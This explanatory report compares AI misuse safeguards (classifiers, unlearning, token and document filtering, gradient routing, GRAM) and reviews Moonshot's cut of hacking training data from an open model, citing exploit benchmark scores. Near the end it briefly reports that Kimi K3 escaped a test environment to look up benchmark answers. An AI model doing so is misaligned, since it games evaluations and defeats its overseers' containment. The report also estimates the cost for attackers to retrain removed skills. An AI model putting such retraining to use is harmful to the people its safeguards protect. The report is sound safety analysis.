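The last two researchers used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, largely without interruption. Anthropic had intended the classifier to allow this sort of work, because the classifier was built to keep novices away from known weapons of mass destruction. New toxins might become painkillers or poisons, and the requests can look the same in both cases. Anthropic concluded that in such areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to verified users.

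That conclusion seems right, but it means relying heavily on identity checks, and these cases show how hard those are. One account turned out to belong to a reseller, and more than a dozen unrelated customers were using it.

Removal would not have solved the problem either, because a developer who filters virology out of a corpus also has to distinguish useful from dangerous work, but months earlier and without knowing who will ask or why.

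### Classifiers and removal compared

The table compares the methods on speed of updating, cost to legitimate users, and protection once someone else has the weights.

| Method | Time to correct a mistake | Cost to legitimate users | If someone steals the weights | In an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Hours to weeks | False alarms, with exemptions possible | None | None, if the user leaves them out |
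| Refusal training | A further round of training | Needless refusals | Very little | Very little |
| Unlearning | A short round of fine-tuning | Heavy loss in nearby subjects with RMU | Little | Little |
| Pretraining filtering | Weeks or months of new pretraining | Some loss of related knowledge, mostly unmeasured | Some, until the thief retrains the model | Some, until a user retrains it or supplies the knowledge |

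Classifiers are clearly best on speed, but a safeguard that is easy to change is also easy to switch off by accident.

An average refusal rate of 0.05% is negligible for people who write code or emails, but it understates the effect on legitimate chemists and biologists, who get most of the false alarms. When Anthropic updated its classifier in the 2025 rapid-response experiment, false alarms on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The great advantage of classifiers is that a company can turn them off for one laboratory and keep them on for everyone else. If the company had removed the knowledge from the model instead, it would need a second set of weights to do this, as in O'Brien's two-model plan.

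Data filtering and classifiers both require little extra compute. The most thorough filter in *Deep Ignorance* added a one-time 0.83% to the compute used for training, while the newest classifiers add about 1% to the compute used every time the model runs.

If a model is stolen, data filtering becomes the stronger safeguard, because the thief can run the model without its classifiers but would have to retrain a filtered model to restore the hazardous knowledge. In its May 2025 argument, Anthropic relied on its security to prevent theft, and judged that stealing the model would be very difficult for the vast majority of attackers.

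Competitors can also copy Claude's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic warns in its September report that its safeguards do not carry over to such copies. It also found that a copy can gain dangerous biological abilities even from answers that contain little biology, so removing hazardous text from Claude's training data might not prevent this either.

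Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same access as someone who steals a closed model's weights. Data filtering is therefore the better option for open models too, even though it is slow to update and withholds knowledge from legitimate users.

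## Filtering single tokens and confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering withholds useful knowledge partly because most filters remove whole documents. One web page that Rathi and Radford used to train their classifier is about growing vegetables without soil, and it mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. A document filter for medical text must either remove the whole page, including the gardening information, or keep the sentence about bacteria.

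Two lines of research try to remove hazardous knowledge more precisely. The first removes individual tokens from the training data and keeps the rest of the page. The second lets the model train on the unwanted text but confines what it learns from that text to a small set of weights, which the developer can delete afterwards.

### Choosing the tokens

Rathi and Radford couldn't train models large enough to be dangerous, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. They tried to remove the medical knowledge while preserving the models' knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

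Radford had some reason to think that a few words in a document can teach a model something. He was the lead author of the 2019 paper on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The model's training documents were in English, but some quoted a little French, and the model picked up basic French from these quotations. A filter that looked for French documents would have missed them.

Labels for single tokens are harder to get than labels for whole documents. The researchers got theirs from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's activations into thousands of features, each tending to respond to one kind of content. In Google's open model Gemma 2, for example, one feature responds to general references to health and another to research on a particular drug. Claude models described each feature and sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding features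 with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical ones.

A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four or more standard deviations above their average. A token next to a medical one was then also labeled medical if any medical feature responded to it at all, and the program repeated this step until no new tokens qualified. In the phrase "insert the catheter", "catheter" might qualify by itself, and the label might then spread to "the" and from there to "insert".

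This version of Gemma has 9 billion parameters, so running it over a whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute. The researchers instead used its labels on 8.2 million tokens to train a classifier with 224 million parameters. The classifier reads text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show whether the subject is disease or computers. Its F1 score on web text was 0.894.

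### Masking a token or deleting it

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering a medical token out of pretraining. In loss masking, the model still reads the token as context for later words but isn't trained to predict it. In removal, the model isn't trained to predict the token either, and a placeholder replaces it so the model never reads it.

If the classifier flags "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "She waited while they inserted the catheter, then drove home", both masking and removal still train the model to predict "then drove home". Masking leaves the flagged words in the context, so the model may learn a little about catheters by using them to make that prediction. Removal prevents this, but the model then has to learn from incomplete sentences.

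A document filter would also remove the text about the drive home. To measure the difference, the researchers trained models with 521 million parameters on corpora with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered out. When both methods damaged medical prediction equally, token filtering damaged biology prediction less. The document classifier had a higher F1 score at its own task (0.941), so token filtering probably did better because it removed smaller pieces of text, rather than because it had a better classifier.

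### How much slower the model learns medicine

The main measure in the study is compute slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

The slowdown is the computing used to train a filtered model divided by the computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30, and removing single tokens produced one of more than 7,000. Both slowdowns grew steadily with model size, from 61 million parameters upward.

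Each further improvement in prediction takes much more computing than the one before, so a 7,000-fold slowdown can correspond to only a moderate loss of skill. Here, though, the loss was also large by ordinary standards. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, while their scores outside medicine held up except for a slight drop in biology. When Rathi and Radford asked for written answers, one model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

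The methods differed in how much fine-tuning on medical text it took to restore the knowledge. At the largest model size, catching up with the unfiltered model took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper. It took 3 times as many after loss masking and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The last figure is surprisingly low, given that *Deep Ignorance* found filtering whole documents far more effective than safeguards added later. One possible reason is that O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more aggressively.

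Filtering might leave a model unable to recognise a subject, and so unable to refuse questions about it. To test this, the researchers trained chat versions of their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

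Rathi and Radford think the model learns to tell familiar from unfamiliar text, which is easier than understanding the subject. If so, it will struggle to make distinctions within the removed subject. Consistent with this, their filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out all of virology could probably train the model to refuse virology questions, but probably not to refuse only the dangerous ones.

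### What bad labels do to a filter

The classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random. If it is right with probability *a* and the researchers flip a share *r* of its labels, then:

error rate = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

With *a* at 0.89, flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The increase is less than ten points because some flips correct existing mistakes. The slowdown dropped sharply with the first additional errors, then levelled off, so a mediocre classifier may be little better than a poor one.

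The developer can compensate by filtering out anything that might be medical. This removes nearly all the medical text and a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. The researchers found that this worked better with larger models, though the stricter filters made models worse at everything.

Cheaper labels were also good enough in some cases. When Claude labelled whole sentences or documents and every token inherited the label, the resulting token classifier filtered only slightly worse. A large token classifier trained on a small one's labels became more accurate than the small one, whereas a large document classifier became less accurate than the classifier that supplied its labels.

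### Deciding where a model learns something

Gradient routing deals with imperfect labels differently. During training, a program uses the model's errors to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change needed in each weight. Normally every weight changes, but with gradient routing the developer blocks some of the changes depending on the text, so that virology papers, for instance, mostly change one small group of weights. Deleting that group after training should remove most of the model's knowledge of virology.

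Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In their main language experiment, they tried to produce a small model without knowledge of forests. They added extra neurons to some layers and trained the model on children's stories so that stories about trees mainly changed the extra neurons' weights. They then deleted those neurons and briefly retrained the model to repair the damage.

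Anyone who can label the forest stories can also filter them out of the training data. Filtering gave the most durable result when every forest story was labelled. When some were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

The researchers attribute this to an effect they call absorption. The labelled stories build up features in the reserved neurons that help predict text about forests. When the model trains on an unlabelled forest story, those features are already active and its errors are smaller, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's activations. After training, Oregon, Texas and Sacramento were also closely associated with that number, although the researchers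 had not routed them.

Their one test on dangerous biology was crude. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting the neurons hurt the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than its predictions of the WMDP biology papers. After some repair training and a tiny amount of retraining on biology, the remaining increase in error was 0.182 for the biology papers and 0.032 for ordinary text. The method therefore achieved some separation between biology and general knowledge, but a developer would need much cleaner separation.

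### Anthropic's version

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, introduced selective gradient masking (SGTM). The 2024 method blocked the error signal as it travelled back through the network, which disturbed the training of other weights and still let some of the unwanted knowledge through. SGTM calculates all the weight changes normally, then discards the unwanted ones. It also switches off the reserved weights for some of the harmless text, so that the model learns to work without them.

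The researchers first tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens:

leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With a data filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. When knowledge was confined to removable weights, leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, though all these models are tiny.

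For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM removed more knowledge of biology than either filter. It preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the broad filter, but less than the narrow one. SGTM slowed the learning of everything else as much as wasting 5% to 6% of the computing would have.

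The researchers then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Narrow filter | 85 million |
| Broad filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The whole training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so undoing SGTM took two thirds as much text as first teaching the subject. Part of this durability may come from the model being weaker overall. The researchers compared it with a narrowly filtered model that they had stopped training early, so that both were equally good at other subjects, and the two caught up at about the same time.

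### One training step in GRAM

SGTM produces two versions of a model, one with the reserved weights and one without. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) extend this to several subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes the method. AE Studio, a consulting company that also does AI safety research, developed it with Anthropic.

In the main experiment, each layer has its usual general weights and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each module is a tenth the size of the general block beside it.

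Suppose the next batch of training text comes from virology papers. The general weights and the virology module both process it, and the model adds their outputs to predict the next token. The other three modules are off. The training program calculates how the active weights should change to reduce the error. It always updates the virology module, but updates the general weights only half the time, at random.

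The model predicts ordinary text with its general weights, which are updated on every batch. In a fifth of these batches, the program also switches on one randomly chosen module, which contributes to the prediction and is updated too.

| Part of the model | Virology text: predicts | Virology text: updates | Ordinary text: predicts and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| General weights | Always | Half the time | Always |
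| Virology module | Always | Always | About 1 batch in 20 |
| Each other module | Never | Never | About 1 batch in 20 |

The researchers deliberately let the general weights learn from some of the virology text, although in Anthropic's simpler account only the module does. In tests on children's stories, when special topics could never change the general weights, the model was worse at those topics even with the module on. Always allowing such changes made the model very good at the topics, but it kept much more of the knowledge after the module was removed. The researchers compromised on a setting in between, which leaves some virology in the general weights.

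Without the random modules in ordinary batches, the model handled ordinary stories well with all modules off but noticeably worse with one on, because that module had never been trained on ordinary text.

### Sixteen models from one

After training, the developer decides which modules to use:

layer output = general weights + *v* × virology + *c* × cybersecurity + *n* × nuclear physics + *s* × specialised code

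Each letter is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations, and a developer who relied on filtering would have to train a separate model for each. A vaccine laboratory might get *v* = 1 with the rest at 0, and the general public might get all four at 0.

Roland and colleagues tested 6 of the 16 configurations: all modules off, each module on alone, and all four on. With all four on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with more than one on. Extrapolating from these six, we can expect that the other ten will probably work too.

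A company that serves several versions of a model still has to store all the modules, so a thief who took the complete set of weights would get the modules too.

### Stories, science papers and seven sizes

The researchers scored their models by compute ratio, which is roughly the slowdown turned upside down:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach the same error ÷ its whole training run

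A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as one trained normally on all the data, and 0.5 means it is as good as that model was halfway through training.

The first experiment used two million short stories for children, sorted into 48 topics, and a model with 26 million parameters. Four of the topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules. The table gives average compute ratios, and the last column gives them for the removed topics after the researchers fine-tuned the model on some of the missing stories.

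| Method | Ordinary topics | Special topic kept | Special topics removed | Removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Filtered model with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM is almost indistinguishable from filtering. A model that has never encountered a story about aliens can still predict most of the words in one, which is why the ratio for removed topics is as high as 0.77. MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. Fine-tuning reversed nearly all of its effect, as it had with RMU in earlier studies.

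The second experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of the four dual-use subjects. The specialised code was Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering in what the model kept, what was removed and how well the removal survived fine-tuning. Most of MaxEnt's effect again disappeared.

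The adapters deserve more attention. The researchers trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each dual-use subject, which is close to O'Brien's two-model plan. In the realistic experiment, the adapters worked about as well as GRAM and used no more computing in total than one ordinary training run. That answers Anthropic's objection about the cost of offering two versions, at least at this size. The researchers caution that adapters suited their small dual-use datasets but may lack the capacity for larger datasets.

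GRAM did better than adapters when several modules were switched on at once and when some of the training data was unlabelled. Switching on several adapters together made the model worse at every subject, while GRAM's modules combined well. The test with unlabelled data used a model with 400 million parameters and labels on only half of the training data. The filtered and adapter models treated unlabelled text as ordinary, so they learned the dual-use subjects from it and had a compute ratio of 0.85 on them. GRAM trained on unlabelled text with every module on, and its ratio after deletion was 0.60.

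That is good evidence for absorption, but the missing labels were a randomly chosen half. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes, such as overlooking a whole style of writing, and Roland and colleagues list this as a question for future work. The effect is also modest, since 0.60 corresponds to a slowdown of about 1.7 times, compared with 1.2 times for filtering. Rathi and Radford's slowdown of 7,000 times comes from a different calculation and a subject that made up much more of the training data, so comparing it with these figures doesn't show which method is better.

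The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. With both methods, larger models fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects, although Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models still did better on those subjects than the smaller ones.

The two largest model sizes had only one training run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the subject it kept was so far from the trend that the researchers attributed it to poorly chosen settings and plotted their guess at the right value.

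Anthropic also reports that getting around the protection became relatively harder as models grew. The test exaggerates this trend, because the attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject while the training data grew with the model. Those tokens amounted to over a fifth of the text from which an ordinary model learned the subject for the smallest model, and about 1/500 for the largest. Researchers would need to give the attacker more text as the training data grows, or measure how much text the attacker needs to catch up with an ordinary model. Rathi and Radford did the latter and found that larger models needed proportionally less text.

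### What stands between GRAM and a product

All of these scores come from predicting text. Nobody has checked whether a GRAM model with its virology module deleted would fail at a virology task, or whether one with the module on would be useful to a virologist. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the further training needed to turn a raw model into an assistant would blur the separation between the modules and the general weights.

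They add that using GRAM in production would take a lot of work and bring complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. Anthropic says the method has not been applied to any of its production models and that the company is "not sure it ever will be".

Some problems would remain even if GRAM worked perfectly at full scale. Like a filter, it can't cleanly separate knowledge that is too entangled. Shilov and colleagues expect that an attacker could still put the missing information in the prompt, as with filtered models, and the same is probably true of GRAM. In *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a LessWrong user asked what happens once models keep learning after release and can rederive what they lack. The three experiments don't address this because, apart from the deliberate attacks, all their models stopped learning when training ended.

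### From an outside programme into Anthropic

Gradient routing is the clearest case so far of an outside idea entering a leading AI company. The four core contributors to the 2024 paper were at MATS, which describes itself as an independent initiative that connects new researchers with mentors. By December 2025, two of them, Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, listed Anthropic as their affiliation on the SGTM paper. Cloud also co-wrote the GRAM paper.

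| Work | Who did it | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing, 2024 | Researchers at MATS | MATS, the funding platform Manifund and the Long Term Future Fund, a charitable fund |
| SGTM, December 2025 | Igor Shilov, an Anthropic Fellow, with Anthropic staff and others | The Anthropic Fellows Program |
| Token filtering, early 2026 | Neil Rathi (Anthropic and Stanford) and Alec Radford (independent) | MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, for Rathi |
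| GRAM, July 2026 | Eight authors from AE Studio, two from Anthropic and one independent | AE Studio, with computing for the largest experiments from Anthropic and others |

Anthropic set up the Fellows Program to give outside researchers funding and mentors from its own staff for about six months. SGTM is therefore largely Anthropic's own work, but Shilov and colleagues present it as an improved version of the 2024 method and thank the AE Studio team for sharing early results. AE Studio was evidently working on gradient routing before the GRAM collaboration became public. It pays for such research from its consulting business, according to its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition*.

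So the idea reached Anthropic's research through people, citations and joint authorship. It hasn't reached Claude, as far as anyone has disclosed.

Anthropic has cited the research on modular training in its public arguments, though. In July 2026, many technology companies signed a letter defending open-weight models, and Anthropic was the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a post published by Anthropic that there "may be promising methods" for making such models safer, and gave this research as an example. A day later, the company edited the post to note that the research was a collaboration with AE Studio.

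GRAM could work for an open model if the developer deleted the dual-use modules before releasing the weights. Judd Rosenblatt, one of its authors, proposed it in The Wall Street Journal as the centrepiece of a national strategy for American open models. According to AE Studio's summary of the article, the removal "held even when attackers tried to train it back in". But those attackers used about half a million tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used almost 600 times as many against their filtered models.

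## Moonshot's filtered open model and what other developers disclose

Deleting a model's dangerous parts before publishing its weights, as Rosenblatt suggested, is still only a proposal. In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup and one of the leading open-weight developers, took the simpler step of removing material about cyberattacks from the training of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights. It also reported how well a version trained with that material could write exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to take control of it. OpenAI never published such a comparison for gpt-oss.

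K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to Antipov (2026) in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which the company released in July, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

### How a coding model learned to hack

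Moonshot found that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the later training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it this skill. The company traced the skill to security text in the general midtraining data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did about it.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Suppose the task is to repair an image viewer that crashes. The model reads the code, finds the mistake in how the viewer uses memory, and corrects it. The program then opens some images and rewards the model if the viewer no longer crashes. A model that gets good at this has learned to find memory errors, a skill that is also useful to an attacker.

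Moonshot removed the security material from both sources and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It would presumably have kept the image viewer and removed a task that rewarded the model for breaking into a program. According to Antipov, Moonshot thinks that a model that gets better at general programming, debugging and long tasks also gets better at hacking, even when nobody trains it to hack. Marosi and Antal found the same kind of spillover in their experiments with chess and programming.

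The cuts also came late, because K3 was already a finished model and K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 knew about security. NVIDIA, which offers K3 on its platform, notes that Moonshot's model card for K3 does not disclose the pretraining datasets, so outsiders can't tell whether the company filtered those as well. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, O'Brien and colleagues kept the unwanted text away from their models from the start of training. Moonshot's approach is closer to Anthropic's decision to leave training aimed at cyber tasks out of Claude Opus 5.

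It is unclear where Moonshot got the idea. The company announced the cuts in a launch post rather than a technical report, and Maier mentions no outside research on filtering when describing the cyber section. Moonshot may not have needed any, because once it had traced the skill to two kinds of data, removing them was the obvious thing to try.

The cuts appear to have covered only cybersecurity, since no account of the launch mentions a filter for biology or chemistry. On BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, K3.1 Pro scored 80.6%, within about one percentage point of the best closed model in Moonshot's comparison.

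### Two tasks out of twenty-one

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test called xdev-bench-hard. Its tasks use real, recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel and a mail server. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It works alone in an isolated environment, where it has to take control of the program and retrieve hidden text as proof. It has three attempts at each task and no strict limit on time or output length.

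*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives four scores from the test. The last column is an inference from those scores.

| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Without the cuts, the additional training would have raised K3's score by 57.2 points. The cuts took back 9.5 of them:

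share of the gain removed = (90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17%

So about five sixths of the improvement in hacking survived a deliberate attempt to prevent it.

Even the 17% is uncertain. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21. Moonshot might have used 42 or 63 tasks, but then all four counts would have to be multiples of two or three, respectively, by coincidence. If there were 21, the version with the cuts completed two fewer tasks than the version without them. If the two versions were equally capable and their results differed on only two tasks, the version without the cuts would still do better on both a quarter of the time.

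AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said the comparison showed filtering had reduced the model's offensive performance. That is plausible, since removing relevant training usually weakens a skill somewhat. But two tasks are too few to establish that filtering had this effect, let alone how large it was.

The test could also be hiding part of the effect. The version without the cuts had almost reached the maximum score, and three attempts per task give a weaker model extra chances to catch up. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, then:

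score = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

By this formula, a single attempt would succeed about 54% of the time without the cuts and 42% with them, while K3 would succeed 13% of the time. The cuts would have removed a little under 30% of the gain over K3. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and a model that fails one twice will probably fail it again, so this is only an illustration of how much the three attempts could matter. Moonshot could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the results of single attempts.

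K3.1 Pro's score of 81% may overstate how often it could break into programs. As Antipov points out, the test supplied the vulnerable code and a hint, whereas an attacker would usually have to find the flaw first. The score may also understate the risk, because an attacker can make more than three attempts and pick the easiest target.

It is also unclear how much the cuts affected ordinary programming ability. Moonshot says the model kept its general coding ability, and the finished model certainly codes well. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports independent scores of 67% for K3.1 Pro and 13% for K3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. But these scores compare the new model with the old one, and the accounts of the launch don't include coding scores for the version without the cuts.

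### Staying behind the frontier

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It did not try to make K3.1 Pro bad at hacking. According to Maier, the company argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

By that standard, a small reduction can be enough. On Moonshot's own test, the version without the cuts would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model, by what looks like one task, while the released version finished one task behind it. If the scores are right, the cuts kept Moonshot from publishing what would have been the best open model at writing exploits, of the four models in the table.

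The omissions from K3.1 Pro's training did little to limit what attackers could get. They could download DeepSeek's model instead, or use K3.1 Pro and fail slightly more often.

Like OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open models, Moonshot's rule sets no absolute limit. Closed models improved quickly at cyberattacks during 2026, and under this rule open models could match them a few months later without anyone deciding whether that level of ability was safe to release openly. Maier adds that nobody outside the company can check the key comparison, between K3.1 Pro and closed models on an internal benchmark.

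Moonshot also argued for openness on the grounds that a free model lets more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review, and that capability should spread gradually. This argument has some merit. In an online discussion, one commenter argued that language models find insecure code more easily than they build working exploits, so anyone really trying to secure a system should have the advantage over attackers. The same commenter noted that most attacks hit systems nobody is really trying to secure. Releasing a model with 2.8 trillion parameters won't lead a small company to start auditing its ten-year-old mail server.

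### What outsiders have tested

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government bodies that test AI models, found K3 significantly less capable than the best US models at developing exploits. In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models. K3 attempted the attacks when asked and its safeguards did not prevent this, so it was limited only by its lack of ability.

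Those results are for the older model, K3. K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks on Moonshot's test, so the July evaluation is a poor guide to what people can now download. No comparable government evaluation of K3.1 Pro appears to be public.

The outside security scores for K3.1 Pro come from Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models. It tested the model at launch, before Moonshot had released the weights. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the company's Cyber Index, up from 41% for K3 and ahead of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash at 57%. On one part of the index, the score rose from 58% to 95%.

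The index measures defensive skills. In its tasks, a model looks for flaws in source code, confirms that they are real and repairs them without breaking anything else, and no task involves building a working exploit (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The part on which K3.1 Pro scored 95% has 131 tasks, each from a different open-source project.

So K3.1 Pro was better than DeepSeek's model at finding and fixing flaws and slightly worse at exploiting them. A filter that removed material on attacking systems but kept material on debugging would produce this pattern. If Moonshot's filter did that, it would be an encouraging sign that filtering can separate attacking computer systems from defending them, a question Casper and colleagues left open. But the difference on the exploit test is probably a single task, and two companies' models can differ for many reasons. Running the Cyber Index on the unfiltered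 version, which only Moonshot can do, would be a much better test.

The separation can't be complete in any case. An attacker also has to find a flaw and confirm it is real, and K3.1 Pro is now very good at both.

Moonshot released the weights in early November, as promised. 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on signals from real users' sessions, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. The ranking, based on more than 17,500 sessions with K3.1 Pro, shows that people find the model useful, but it doesn't measure hacking ability.

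### Could someone train the skill back in?

At launch, Antipov wrote that nobody knew how hard it would be to restore the skill, and that Moonshot had given no independent evidence that its method would last. A month after the release, there still seems to be no published test.

The arithmetic for a rough estimate is simple. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 305 million tokens. For K3.1 Pro, counting only the parameters that are active for each token, the same amount of training would take:

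6 × 104 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

At the speed Maiwald and colleagues assumed for an H100 chip, that comes to about 157 chip-hours, or roughly $630 at $4 an hour. A model this large would probably run less efficiently than their small protein models, so the actual cost could be several times higher.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision, by 问舟's figures, and about 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Just holding the larger version would take 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and ordinary training needs several times as much memory. This rules out hobbyists with a gaming computer, but not a criminal group that could rent a cluster for a few days. There are also techniques that need less memory because they train a small add-on and leave the compressed weights unchanged.

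It is unknown whether 305 million tokens would be enough. Moonshot removed practice tasks as well as text, and replacing the practice takes a lot of computation because the model has to attempt each task many times while a program checks the results. But public databases and blogs describe thousands of old software flaws in detail, so the raw material is much easier to find than good data on biological weapons. The attacker also has little skill to restore, about one task in ten by Moonshot's figures.

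### Safeguard or publicity

Kyle O'Brien, who by then thought the 2025 paper had been too optimistic about filtering, said one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of "safetywashing", or making a product look safer than it is. The results were weak, O'Brien said, and the headlines did not reflect this. According to the headline on the Reuters story, which AsiaOne carried, Moonshot had curbed the model's hacking ability, but the text included both scores.

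Another participant in that discussion suspected a different trick. The participant thought companies that market data filtering tend to show off a strong model and then publish a much worse one under the same name, to get credit for openness while giving up little. The participant expected the weights of K3.1 Pro to be inconsequential.

That prediction looks wrong. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the same size the company described in October. The Agent Arena result also fits this, although Arena could have tested the model through Moonshot's own service.

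O'Brien's criticism holds up better, but Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the evidence against itself. A company interested only in publicity could have announced that it had removed hacking data and left out the 81% figure. Maier calls the with-and-without comparison rare and suggests that people ask other developers, few of whom have offered one, to provide it.

Moonshot had several reasons to want to look careful. Governments, technology companies and security researchers were increasingly worried that AI would make hacking easier and cheaper. In July, the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, K3 drew more scrutiny when it escaped from a test environment and went online to find the answers to a benchmark.

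Moonshot also faced pressure from Beijing. A week before the launch, China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering software flaws. A developer of open models would have to take such a rule seriously, because publishing weights makes a model available abroad. The draft probably didn't cause the cuts, since Moonshot must have removed the data before the final training, and a week is very little time to retrain a model of this size. But the company could have seen the rules coming, or given the cuts more prominence in its announcement because of them.

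The size of the effect matters more than Moonshot's motives. The company took a real measure and reported it fairly openly, but its model still solved 17 of what were probably 21 exploit tasks. Calling that a curb on hacking ability is accurate, but most readers would imagine a much stronger effect.

### What other developers disclose

Most large developers disclose less than Moonshot did. The documents eight other developers released in 2024 and 2025 are as vague about filtering as the ones O'Brien and colleagues had reviewed.

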